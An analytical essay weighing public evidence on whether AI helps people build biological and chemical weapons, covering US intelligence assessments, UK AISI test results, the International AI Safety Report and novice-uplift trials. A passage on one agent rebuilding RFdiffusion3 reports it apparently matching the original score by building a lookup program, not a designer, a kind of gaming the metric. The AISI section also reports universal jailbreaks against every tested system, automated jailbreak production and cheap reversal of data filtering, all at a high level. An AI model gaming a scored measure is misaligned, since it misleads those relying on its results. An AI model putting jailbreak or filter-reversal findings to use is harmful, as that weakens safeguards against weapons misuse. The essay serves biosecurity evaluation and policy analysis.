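A hypothetical reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the analysts see a serious near-term danger from AI and CBRN weapons. If analysts who see no danger always stay silent, and those who see one publish it nine times in ten, silence should lower the reader's estimate to about 9 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If those who see a danger would publish it only three times in ten, silence should lower the estimate only to about 41 percent (0.35 ÷ 0.85).

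A few things in the documents bear on which case is closer to the truth.

The analysts may have judged the risk to be low. The agencies say the assessment covers "the most direct, serious threats", so a danger they thought minor would not belong in it. But they do include reassuring judgments when a subject is prominent enough. In 2026 they wrote that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". They made no similar statement about AI and biological weapons, so readers can reasonably guess that the analysts' estimate was low but can't cite the assessment for it.

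The outlook of only about a year is not a good explanation for leaving out a biological danger that was several years off, because the same edition looked further ahead on other subjects. It estimated how many missiles would be able to reach the United States by 2035. It also gave a whole section to quantum computers that can break today's encryption, although no country had yet built one and the analysts could offer no clear date for when one would.

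**The evidence may be secret.** The National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. The analysts described foreign chemical and biological programmes in public, so the whole subject is not secret, but describing how a particular laboratory uses AI might reveal how the agencies found out. The public text contains no evidence for or against this explanation.

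I find it at least as plausible that there may be little evidence to keep secret. In the weapons section, the analysts conceded that dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, "challenge the [intelligence community's] ability to collect on and detect" new weapons work. A scientist who asks a model a question buys nothing and need not contact anyone abroad, so spies have less to notice. Three months later, Trump told the director to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI, which suggests that he wanted more than he was getting.

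Some omissions mean very little, because people cut and rearrange texts for many reasons. The written statement for the Senate included a line on North Korea's biological and chemical weapons, "which it might use during a conflict". Speaking to the Senate, Gabbard mentioned the weapons but not their possible use. In the House the next day, Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, left out the whole line, which does not suggest that North Korea had given up the weapons.

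The cyber section of the 2026 assessment doesn't mention AI, and the AI section says only that the technology could "influence" hacking. Yet in the same week, the director told both committees that AI would likely accelerate cyber threats. A reader who relied on the cyber section alone would have badly underestimated the agencies' concern about AI and hacking, and a reader who relies on the weapons section could make the same mistake about AI and weapons.

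### Subjects that disappeared

Political priorities also affect what the assessments cover. Gabbard told senators that the 2026 assessment followed "the structure of priorities" in the President's National Security Strategy. The foreword also warns against assuming that every problem is equally important to the United States.

Climate is the clearest case. The 2023 edition has a section on climate change, and the 2024 edition has one on environmental change and extreme weather. The 2025 edition omits the subject, which Global Relay called a reversal from earlier assessments, including those of Trump's first term. The only related remark in the 2026 edition is that extreme weather indirectly drives migration. Climate change continued between March 2024 and March 2025, whether or not one considers it a security problem.

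The 2026 assessment gives disinformation less attention than the 2025 assessment did. The 2025 edition had a section on China's "malign influence activities", which predicted that China would use such methods more often in coming years as it adopted AI. The 2026 edition has no such section and uses the word "disinformation" only once, in a list of Russian tools. If the analysts had changed their minds about a threat they had expected to grow, they would probably have explained why.

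A change in the coverage of terrorism matters more for CBRN weapons. The 2023 assessment described violent white supremacists and similar extremists as "the most lethal threat to U.S. persons and interests", and the 2024 edition also has a section on them. The terrorism sections of the 2025 and 2026 editions deal with Islamist groups and, in 2026, with groups aligned with Iran. In October 2024, the Department of Homeland Security judged that domestic extremists and criminals were the most likely users of CBRN materials in the United States. The 2026 terrorism section does not cover CBRN weapons, partly because it leaves out many of the people the department considered most likely to use them.

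Of the four assessments, only the 2024 one mentions terrorists' interest in these weapons in its terrorism pages. This probably reflects a drafting choice, since terrorists are unlikely to have become interested for one year and then stopped.

All this makes it easier to believe that worried analysts might not publish their concerns. But the comparison with climate is imperfect because the Trump administration did not reject the danger from AI and CBRN weapons, and had included it in its own AI Action Plan in July 2025. Officials had no obvious political reason to remove the subject from an assessment eight months later, though they may not have thought it worth the space.

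The 2024 edition also fits poorly with a purely political explanation. President Biden had made AI and biological weapons a priority in his executive order of October 2023, and the White House would presumably have welcomed a strong public judgment. The edition contained half a sentence on chemical weapons and nothing on AI and biology. The assessments contained almost nothing on the subject under Biden or under his successor, who cared rather less about it. I think this suggests thin evidence, or a real lack of alarm about the year ahead, more than political pressure.

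### How independent the analysts are

The agencies describe their work as "independent, and unvarnished" in every edition, and in 2026 Gabbard told both committees that she was giving the intelligence community's assessment, not her personal views. Any agency would make such statements, so judgments that were inconvenient for the government of the day are better evidence of independence.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's judgment on Iran is the best sign that it does not simply write what political leaders find useful. In March 2025 it told the Senate that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Iran's Supreme Leader had not authorised a weapons programme. It also reported that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was at its highest level ever. That summer American forces bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

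Similarly, in 2026 the written statement for the Senate, prepared for the director alone, was less careful than the assessment, which all the agencies had worked on. The statement described Iran's enrichment programme as "obliterated", a word Trump had used about the strikes, and claimed that Iran had made no effort to rebuild. The assessment used the word "devastation" and reported that Iran intended to recover from it. Gabbard didn't use "obliterated" in either spoken statement, and she told senators that before the new war Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage".

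The public assessments also sometimes show which agencies disagree. The 2024 assessment reported a split over the origin of COVID-19. The National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, and the CIA and another agency were undecided. The 2025 assessment reported that the CIA now leaned towards a research-related origin, but it no longer gave the other agencies' positions.

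There are also signs of political influence. The 2026 foreword credits "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border" for a fall in migration, which is not how analysts usually write. The list of contributors is shorter, too. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council worked with "foreign and external partners and experts" as well as the agencies and the rest of the government, but the 2026 foreword mentions only the agencies and the government. The council may still have consulted outsiders without mentioning them. If it didn't, this may not matter much for most subjects, but it could for AI and biology, where companies and universities hold much of the knowledge.

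Political influence in these examples mostly affected which subjects the analysts covered and at what length, while the examples of independence all concern what they wrote about the subjects they did cover. If a future edition states that a named group is using AI to work on a biological weapon, that statement would deserve to be taken seriously whoever is president. The absence of such a statement in 2026 deserves much less weight, perhaps enough to lower an estimate of the risk by a few percentage points. The 2026 assessment also describes what the agencies knew on 14 March 2026, several generations of AI models ago.

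## The UK AI Security Institute's published test results

Sunak announced the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2023 to test AI models inside government. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of its tests on more than 30 models. By then the best models were beating scientists with PhDs on biology questions. Novices were also much more likely to write workable laboratory instructions with AI than with the internet alone.

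AISI's report differs from Annex B and the American intelligence assessments because AISI measured models and people using them. AISI names no threat actor, gives no probability of an attack and warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast. It comes closest to a threat judgment when it says that some of the barriers confining risky research to trained specialists "are eroding". The government had written in Annex B only that AI "could accelerate" the fall in such barriers, and AISI was able to quantify part of that claim.

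### Access to models, and ties to the security services

AISI is part of DSIT, the department that published the 2023 discussion paper. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement of the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons first among the risks that the new name was meant to reflect. The government also said that AISI would assess frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's scientific organisation, and would work with the national security community, including the NCSC. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), described exercises and briefings that the institute had run with national security partners.

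AISI based the Trends Report mainly on its own tests, with some outside research, and doesn't list intelligence among its sources. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had until then mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) says it also shares its chemical and biological findings directly with allied governments. The public report therefore contains only part of AISI's work.

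AI companies give AISI access to their models voluntarily. AISI's staff usually send questions to a model over a connection the company provides, sometimes before the public release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. They often can't fine-tune the model, which President Biden's 2024 memorandum asked American testers to do where appropriate. AISI gives this limit as one reason it may underestimate what models can do.

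### Models against scientists

The table gives the main chemical and biological results. In the last column, percentages that start with "about" are the experts' score multiplied by the lead that AISI reports.

| Test | Compared with | Their score | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | PhD holders or equivalent | 38% | Up to 60% higher, so about 61% |
| Chemistry questions | PhD holders or equivalent | 48% | "Quickly catching up" with biology |
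| Biology troubleshooting | Human experts | 44% | Almost 90% higher, so about 83% |
| Troubleshooting from photographs | Human experts | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Above the experts since mid-2025 |
| Writing a virology protocol | Novices with internet only | Not published | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Practical laboratory tasks | Not published | Not published | Novices with AI "can succeed" |
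| Designing a plasmid | None | None | Models struggled to finish |

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject for the first two tests and kept them private so that developers could not train models on the answers or publish them by accident. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. The models scored about 40 percent below the biologists in 2022 and first overtook them at the start of 2024.

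With 280 questions, a model's score would vary by about 3 percentage points depending on which questions were chosen, so this variation can't explain a 23-point lead. The experts' score is less certain. AISI doesn't give the number of experts, and it counted some people without doctorates as equivalent to those with them, for example if they had worked in biosecurity policy for four years or more. Someone with that background might know little about laboratory technique. The questions also cover so many fields that no scientist would be expected to do well on all of them, and the experts' score of 38 percent suggests that they were often answering questions outside their speciality. A model trained on the literature of all these fields has an advantage on such a test.

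The troubleshooting questions are closer to what a struggling beginner needs. Each is about what to do when an experiment has gone wrong. A model first outperformed the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could do so. Other AI models graded the answers, and AISI says checking the reliability of such graders is still a significant part of its work.

In the version with photographs, the questions are written as if a novice had sent a picture and asked for advice on a problem such as contamination or an instrument reading. The models' advice was far worse than a PhD student's until shortly before mid-2025. This improvement is one of the more important changes in the report, because a beginner often can't describe what has gone wrong. In 2023 the government listed tacit knowledge among the barriers that would persist, and a model that can interpret photographs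 of the bench supplies a little of that knowledge.

### Novices with and without AI

The government admitted in its October 2023 discussion paper that studies had not yet compared AI with web search. AISI has since made that comparison by asking novices to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. One group used frontier AI models and the other used only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

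Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are easy to misread. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made a feasible protocol "almost five times more likely". That would be roughly true only if the internet group almost always failed. If 10 percent of that group succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a 34 percent success rate in the AI group, about three and a half times the internet group's rate. If half of the internet group succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 82 percent, less than double. AISI doesn't publish either group's success rate, so readers can't tell how much AI raised it.

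AISI doesn't publish the number of participants either. If the interval is an ordinary 95 percent one from a simple comparison of two equal groups, its width implies that AISI graded at least 260 or so protocols. Each participant may have written several, so there could be far fewer people. Even the low end of the interval, 2.8, is a large effect.

"Feasible" means a score of at least 5 out of 10 on a marking scheme written by specialists. A lower score means the instructions lack something essential. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) explains how AISI applies such schemes to protocols written by AI alone, using the harmless example of planning the genetic modification of a petunia. An AI grader works up the scheme and stops at the first requirement the answer fails to meet. It does this ten times, and AISI takes the median score.

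Human experts checked a small number of petunia answers that the AI grader had passed and lowered the marks of more than 70 percent, mostly because the answers described a standard component in general terms when the marking scheme required its name. Pencharz and colleagues wondered whether this requirement was too strict, and a lower mark does not always mean a fail. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any claim that relies on an AI grader alone.

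AISI doesn't explain who graded the novices' protocols. A lenient grader would probably have been lenient to both groups, which would distort the comparison between them less than it would distort each group's success rate. But a grader that favoured the fluent, detailed style of AI-written text would help only the group that used AI.

AISI also had a selection of AI-written protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the marks were valid. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI doesn't claim that anyone tested the novices' instructions, although Transformer's wording, that AISI "tested the capability in a real-world wet lab", suggests this.

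### The laboratory studies

A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle liquids, cells and chemicals rather than run computer simulations. AISI's internal wet-lab studies would be the most valuable evidence in the report, but AISI describes them in only two sentences. AISI says that novices with access to an AI model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

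The statement that novices "can succeed" would be true even if only one in fifty did. AISI doesn't publish the number of participants, their success rate, or the results of a group without AI, so the statement doesn't establish that AI improved their chances. Novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, which suggests that it helped, but persistent people probably ask more questions and also do better at laboratory work. Others may have stopped asking because their experiment had already failed.

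A separate 2025 trial, run outside AISI, found less benefit to novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined that trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. The difference may be due to easier tasks, better models or more practised users in AISI's studies. AISI said in 2025 that it hoped to publish more from those studies.

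### Where models still failed

AISI gave models web search and biological software and asked them to design plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA that biologists use routinely in genetic engineering. Designing one on a computer requires identifying the right sequences, finding them in a database, joining them in the correct order and producing a properly formatted file.

Models had become good at the first half of the task, fetching database entries. In the easier version, AISI told the model which entries to fetch. In the harder version, it gave only a general description, and the model had to work out what it needed and where to look. Models could increasingly do both, but they still struggled to complete a whole design, sometimes because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

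AISI nevertheless calls AI-assisted plasmid design "a major shift in capabilities" that might shorten the work from weeks to days. Both findings can be true because someone who knows the field can use a model to do the searching and then correct the order of the pieces, while a novice might not notice the mistake. On this task, the AI of 2025 probably helped trained people more than beginners, the opposite of what one would expect from the protocol study.

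### How well the safeguards held

AISI also tests safeguards by acting as an attacker. A jailbreak gets a model to give answers its developer has forbidden, and a universal jailbreak works on many kinds of forbidden request. AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Defences against biological misuse had improved. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards on the earlier model and more than 7 hours to break those on the later one, about 40 times as long. A novice would presumably need much longer. But this ratio comes from a single pair of models, and AISI found that basic methods still worked against other recent systems. Beaumont reports that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards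 uncovered dozens of weaknesses, which the companies could then start fixing.

Biology is among the best-defended subjects, so these results can't be assumed to apply to chemical weapons, for which AISI published no separate figure. Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public competition covering many kinds of harmful request, capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The effort the company had put into defence mattered more.

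Open-weight models are still the hardest to safeguard, partly because the developer can't fix a model after people have downloaded it. According to outside data that AISI cites, open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months in general ability. If the gap is similar in biology, which AISI didn't measure, good safeguards on closed models delay wide access to a dangerous ability by less than a year. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments can strengthen other defences, such as checks by companies that sell materials.

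A successful jailbreak is limited evidence of danger because AISI measured whether the model complied. AISI cautions that this doesn't capture whether the information was correct or whether a novice could have understood it.

### What AISI leaves out

| Missing from the Trends Report | AISI's reason |
|---|---|
| Details of the high-risk tests | To prevent misuse |
| Names of models and companies | The report shows trends and isn't meant to compare developers |
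| Number of experts behind each baseline | None given |
| Number of novices in the protocol study, and each group's success rate | None given |
| Numbers, tasks and comparison group in the laboratory studies | None given, though it hopes to publish more |

There are strong reasons to keep test questions secret. Publishing a list of the problems that stop people from completing dangerous experiments, with correct answers, could help someone cause harm. Developers might also train future models on the list, which would spoil the test.

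This reason doesn't apply to sample sizes, because the number of participants in a study is of no use to an attacker. AISI has also allowed such details to appear elsewhere. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which covers a trial of AI and hacking that AISI commissioned, gives the number of participants as 157. Researchers outside government have published the full design of a laboratory trial with novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). AISI most likely left these details out because its report is a short public overview of many subjects, but without them nobody outside can properly assess its most important biological findings.

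It is harder to judge whether AISI was right to leave out the model names. Without them, readers can't compare its results with those the companies publish about the same models. AISI has no general objection to naming models, since in 2026 it published hacking results for named models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. A ranking of models by how well they help with virology might tell an attacker which one to use. AISI doesn't give this reason, though it would be better than the one it does give.

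### From a test result to an attack

Suppose that every number in the report is right. Would an attacker with one of these models be more likely to succeed?

The comparison with PhD holders shows who knows more, but it doesn't measure uplift. AISI's test questions are clear and written by people who understand the subject, whereas a novice may ask the wrong question or fail to recognise a wrong answer. Experts may already know what they need. The protocol study is much better evidence of uplift because it compared similar people with and without AI, but its participants only had to write a protocol, not carry it out.

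Pencharz and colleagues call it "unclear" whether a model that gets good marks for written protocols would also be helpful in a laboratory, because written tasks leave out the trial and error that real experiments always involve. AISI therefore went on to test troubleshooting and run laboratory studies.

The hypothetical group from the discussion of Annex B had a 40 percent chance of learning what to do, 10 percent of getting the materials, 20 percent of making the weapon and 50 percent of using it, or 0.4 percent overall. If AI multiplied the odds of the first step by 4.7, the chance of completing that step would rise to 76 percent and the overall chance to about 0.8 percent. If better troubleshooting also doubled the chance of making the weapon, the overall chance would reach 1.5 percent. Neither kind of help would improve the chance of getting the materials. The laboratory studies, about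 which AISI has published least, could therefore matter as much as the protocol result.

Participants in a study also don't have to buy supplies without attracting attention, hide their work from neighbours and police, or turn a laboratory product into something that injures people. If the researchers have arranged access to a model without its safeguards, participants don't have to bypass those either. AISI accepts that its results in controlled settings "may not reflect or generalise to real world effectiveness". Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, devoted a whole review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), to how far such tests are from an estimate of actual risk.

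Other errors lead the tests to understate the risk. AISI often couldn't fine-tune models, didn't give them as much computing time as possible and didn't always build special software around them. A patient attacker with an open-weight model could try all of these. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the usual limits on computing time changes the capability it measures. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also dispute how much protection inexperience gives. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest kind of biological misuse needs only basic skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely on the barrier too much. If they are right, the gap between doing well on a written test and succeeding in practice is smaller for crude attacks than for sophisticated ones.

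Nor do the tests show whether anyone dangerous is trying, and the Trends Report contains no other evidence about intentions.

### The studies of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 AISI published two studies of specialist biological AI, the kind of software the National Academies had examined and that chatbot tests can miss. Both examine whether two common ways of limiting access to it work. They disclose much more than the Trends Report, including model names and detailed results.

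Developers sometimes describe a tool in a scientific paper but keep the program private, to sell it or to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, could rebuild such tools from the description. AISI did the work with SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. The agents had no internet access. They received the training data and either the paper's summary or its full text, and had 12 hours on one graphics chip. Four agents each made three attempts at each of three tools from the summary and three from the full text, 72 attempts in all.

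- **A private tool that designs molecules.** All four agents roughly matched the original on the one measure the researchers scored, whether the molecules were chemically valid.
- **ProteinMPNN, a widely used public tool that designs protein sequences.** Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 percent of the original's score with the full paper and 101 percent with only the summary. The other agents averaged between 77 and 92 percent with the paper.
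- **RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that designs protein structures.** No agent clearly reproduced it. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to match the original, but it had built a program that looked up known structures instead of designing new ones.

An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average. This is a large change, because rebuilding such software used to take a team of specialists, although the researchers tested only part of what each tool does. A chemically valid molecule may have no biological effect. The agents also worked towards the one measure being scored, which the original developers had not done, so a score above 100 percent doesn't mean the rebuilt tool is better than the original. Some of the agents' success may also have come from memory. In 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN, whose code has been public for years, an automated check found signs that the agent recalled details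 that were not in the material supplied. It found few such signs for the private tool.

The other study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), tested a safeguard for openly released tools. Developers leave data about viruses out of the training so that the model learns little about them. The researchers trained models of five sizes with and without the data. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and left the rest of their performance almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. However, much of the loss was in one family of viruses, so the average overstates the protection for other families.

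Someone with the missing data and modest technical skill can also undo the protection, restoring the lost ability for less than $100 of computing time, even in the largest model tested. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the method as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable".

In both studies the researchers supplied the data, which an attacker would have to find. This strengthens the case for controlling access to the most sensitive data, as the Department of Homeland Security recommended in 2024. The results only partly address the National Academies' objection that excluding data would harm medicine. Filtering did not impair work on non-viral proteins, but vaccine researchers need to work on viral ones.

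AISI wrote in its 2025 Trends Report that removing harmful training data looked promising, but that it was unclear how targeted and effective the method could be. The filtering study now answers that question for protein models. The 7-hour figure for biological safeguards is also dated, because AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the production of universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert effort may no longer be a good measure of how hard a system is to break.

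The plasmid result is probably out of date as well, because agents that can build and train a scientific tool over 12 hours seem unlikely to keep putting a few sequences in the wrong order. But AISI has not published a new attempt at the task, and the failures with RFdiffusion3 show that agents still failed at difficult design work. AISI has also published nothing new on novices. Its figures cover models released up to October 2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate laboratory advice, so the 4.7 may well be too low for current models. AISI said in 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but by late November 2026 its website listed only the first.

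## The International AI Safety Report and the public experiments on uplift

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has not published figures showing how much AI helped its novices in the laboratory, but researchers outside government have published figures from their own studies. In the largest trial, novices with AI were no more likely than novices with only the internet to complete the main steps of building a virus, although they got further with most of the work. Since 2025, studies that ask only for written plans or answers have found larger effects. The International AI Safety Report collects this kind of research for governments.

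### Who stands behind the report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit started the report. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, who had also reviewed the British discussion paper published just before the summit. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists China, the European Union and the United Nations among the nominating bodies, but not the United States.

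The panel comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and warns that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that support it. Britain is more involved than most of them, since AISI provides part of the secretariat and the Crown owns the text.

The International AI Safety Report summarises existing research and cites it, so readers can check its claims much more easily than those in Annex B or the American intelligence assessments. For the same reason, it contains little about who is trying to build a weapon. Many governments back the report, which makes it hard to dismiss as one country's politics, but each finding is only as reliable as the study behind it.

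### What changed between the two editions

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) concluded that language models could already produce detailed plans for chemical and biological weapons. Its main evidence was OpenAI's testing of the o1 model. Graders preferred o1's plans to those by people with PhDs 72 percent of the time, and its laboratory instructions 80 percent of the time. These figures compare a model with experts, so they don't measure uplift, and OpenAI had not assessed how useful o1 was to novices.

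The International AI Safety Report also noted that nobody had yet published a test of how well novices carry out laboratory work under a model's instruction. Evaluators used the word "novice" inconsistently, some for any member of the public and others for people with a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject. The report rated the risk of AI spreading nuclear and radiological weapons as lower, mainly because the materials are hard to get.

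By February 2026 the evidence was stronger, though the International AI Safety Report still called it "mixed". The report cited one trial in which AI had given substantial help and several earlier ones that had found little or none. According to the report, this research, together with new tests of the models' knowledge, suggested that AI could help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone. It called for larger studies to confirm this and said it was unclear whether existing tests overstate or understate the risk.

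Specialist tools had also advanced. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used an AI model trained on biological data to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch. The virus infects bacteria, not people. Less than a year earlier, the National Academies had found that no available tool could design a new virus, and had recommended an immediate assessment of the weapons risk if a model became able to do so predictably. One success with a virus that infects bacteria probably doesn't meet that condition, but it comes closer than the committee had thought possible with the tools of early 2025. One survey of 375 specialist tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3 percent. Another found that 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 percent of those were fully open source, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools.

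### Classified research, and safeguards added as a precaution

The 2025 edition says biological and chemical risk is difficult to assess because "much of the relevant research is classified", as quoted in the trade magazine Professional Security. The report's chapter on the subject explains that evidence about malicious actors and the technical problems that delay them stays confidential to prevent misuse. The 2026 edition repeats the point and adds that secrecy particularly affects data on how states use AI.

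Readers learn from this that secret research exists but not what it found, so it gives them no reason to change their estimate of the risk.

Some of the missing evidence may not exist even in secret. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers who tested AI's help with an actual weapon could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Most researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins, such as making an ordinary medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Readers have to judge how closely the stand-in resembles the dangerous task, often without knowing much about either.

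Three leading companies tightened their safeguards in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as "high capability" in biology, and Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after its tests triggered an early warning. Anthropic and OpenAI said they lacked definitive evidence of danger, but acted because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

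"Could not rule out" is a much weaker claim than "found". It also depends on how good the tests were, since a company with a small, noisy trial can rule out very little, even if its model is harmless. The safeguards don't prove that these models gave novices uplift, but they do show that the companies took the possibility seriously enough to accept filters that also block legitimate biologists.

### China's framework

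China, one of the countries that nominate panel members, names the same risk in its own AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator, has issued a version every September since 2024. Even the first mentioned access to knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second warns that extremists or terrorists could use AI to acquire know-how and "even to design, manufacture, synthesize and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, in the translation that China Daily (2025) printed. According to that passage, the risk arises because models learn from broad data that may include the basics of such weapons, and some can look up more. The passage cites no test or incident, names no group and gives no probability. Sheehan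 and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the framework as non-binding and note that it recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, much as the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had done in 2024. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) concentrates on AI agents, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and doesn't mention these weapons. The framework is decent evidence that Chinese officials and their advisers consider the risk worth listing, but it provides no evidence about the size of any uplift.

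### The early trials

RAND's researchers were already comparing AI with web search at the time of the Bletchley summit. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people with varied expertise plan a hypothetical attack, some with one of two language models and some with only the internet. The plans made with and without AI did not differ significantly in quality. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than those made without AI, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial tested the safeguards as well as the models' knowledge.

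OpenAI ran a larger trial the same year with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. It gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, meaning that chance differences between the groups could easily explain both.

A small trial cannot easily distinguish a modest effect from no effect, so such results do not prove that AI made no difference, though people often cite them as proof. Bengio and colleagues add that the participants may have been unrepresentative and that the results quickly became outdated as models improved.

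### Newer trials of written work

In 2025, trials of written work began to show clear gains from AI. Bengio and colleagues single out Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 as showing substantial assistance. Participants in that trial used the model without its usual safeguards on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Later that year, Anthropic reported that people with PhD-level training did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Anthropic described a 2026 trial with 33 PhD-level biologists when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI earned 64 percent of the marks for a plan, compared with 37 percent for those without it. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

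Companies choose how to design and describe their own trials, and outsiders can rarely check the details. When a company reports that its own model helps people plan a biological attack, the finding is more believable because it is awkward for the company. But reporting it also lets the company advertise how capable the model is.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of work done entirely on computers, reports the largest published effect. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer tasks that required programming. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

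However, the novices with AI scored lower on average than the models did alone. On a test of this kind, a novice's score depends mostly on how accurate the model's answers are and how faithfully the novice reproduces them. This is still uplift, but it may disappear when the next step is laboratory work.

### The laboratory trial

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In an account published by METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, a senior researcher writes that it remained unclear whether a novice could turn such knowledge into laboratory work. To find out, the researcher joined Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in running the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

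Active Site recruited 153 people, each with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field, so many knew some of the theory. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and persistence.

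The participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks, which together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, and the participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters used in the public versions.

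The main measure was whether someone completed the middle three tasks, the "core sequence".

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The number of people who succeeded at the core sequence differed by one between the groups, so the trial found no sign that AI helped. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting people's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

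The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The evidence that AI helped is stronger for growing cells. The AI group finished about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. It also had a higher success rate, but the difference was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly, and narrowly missed significance among all participants. The result for all participants deserves more weight, because leaving out people who dropped out can bias a comparison.

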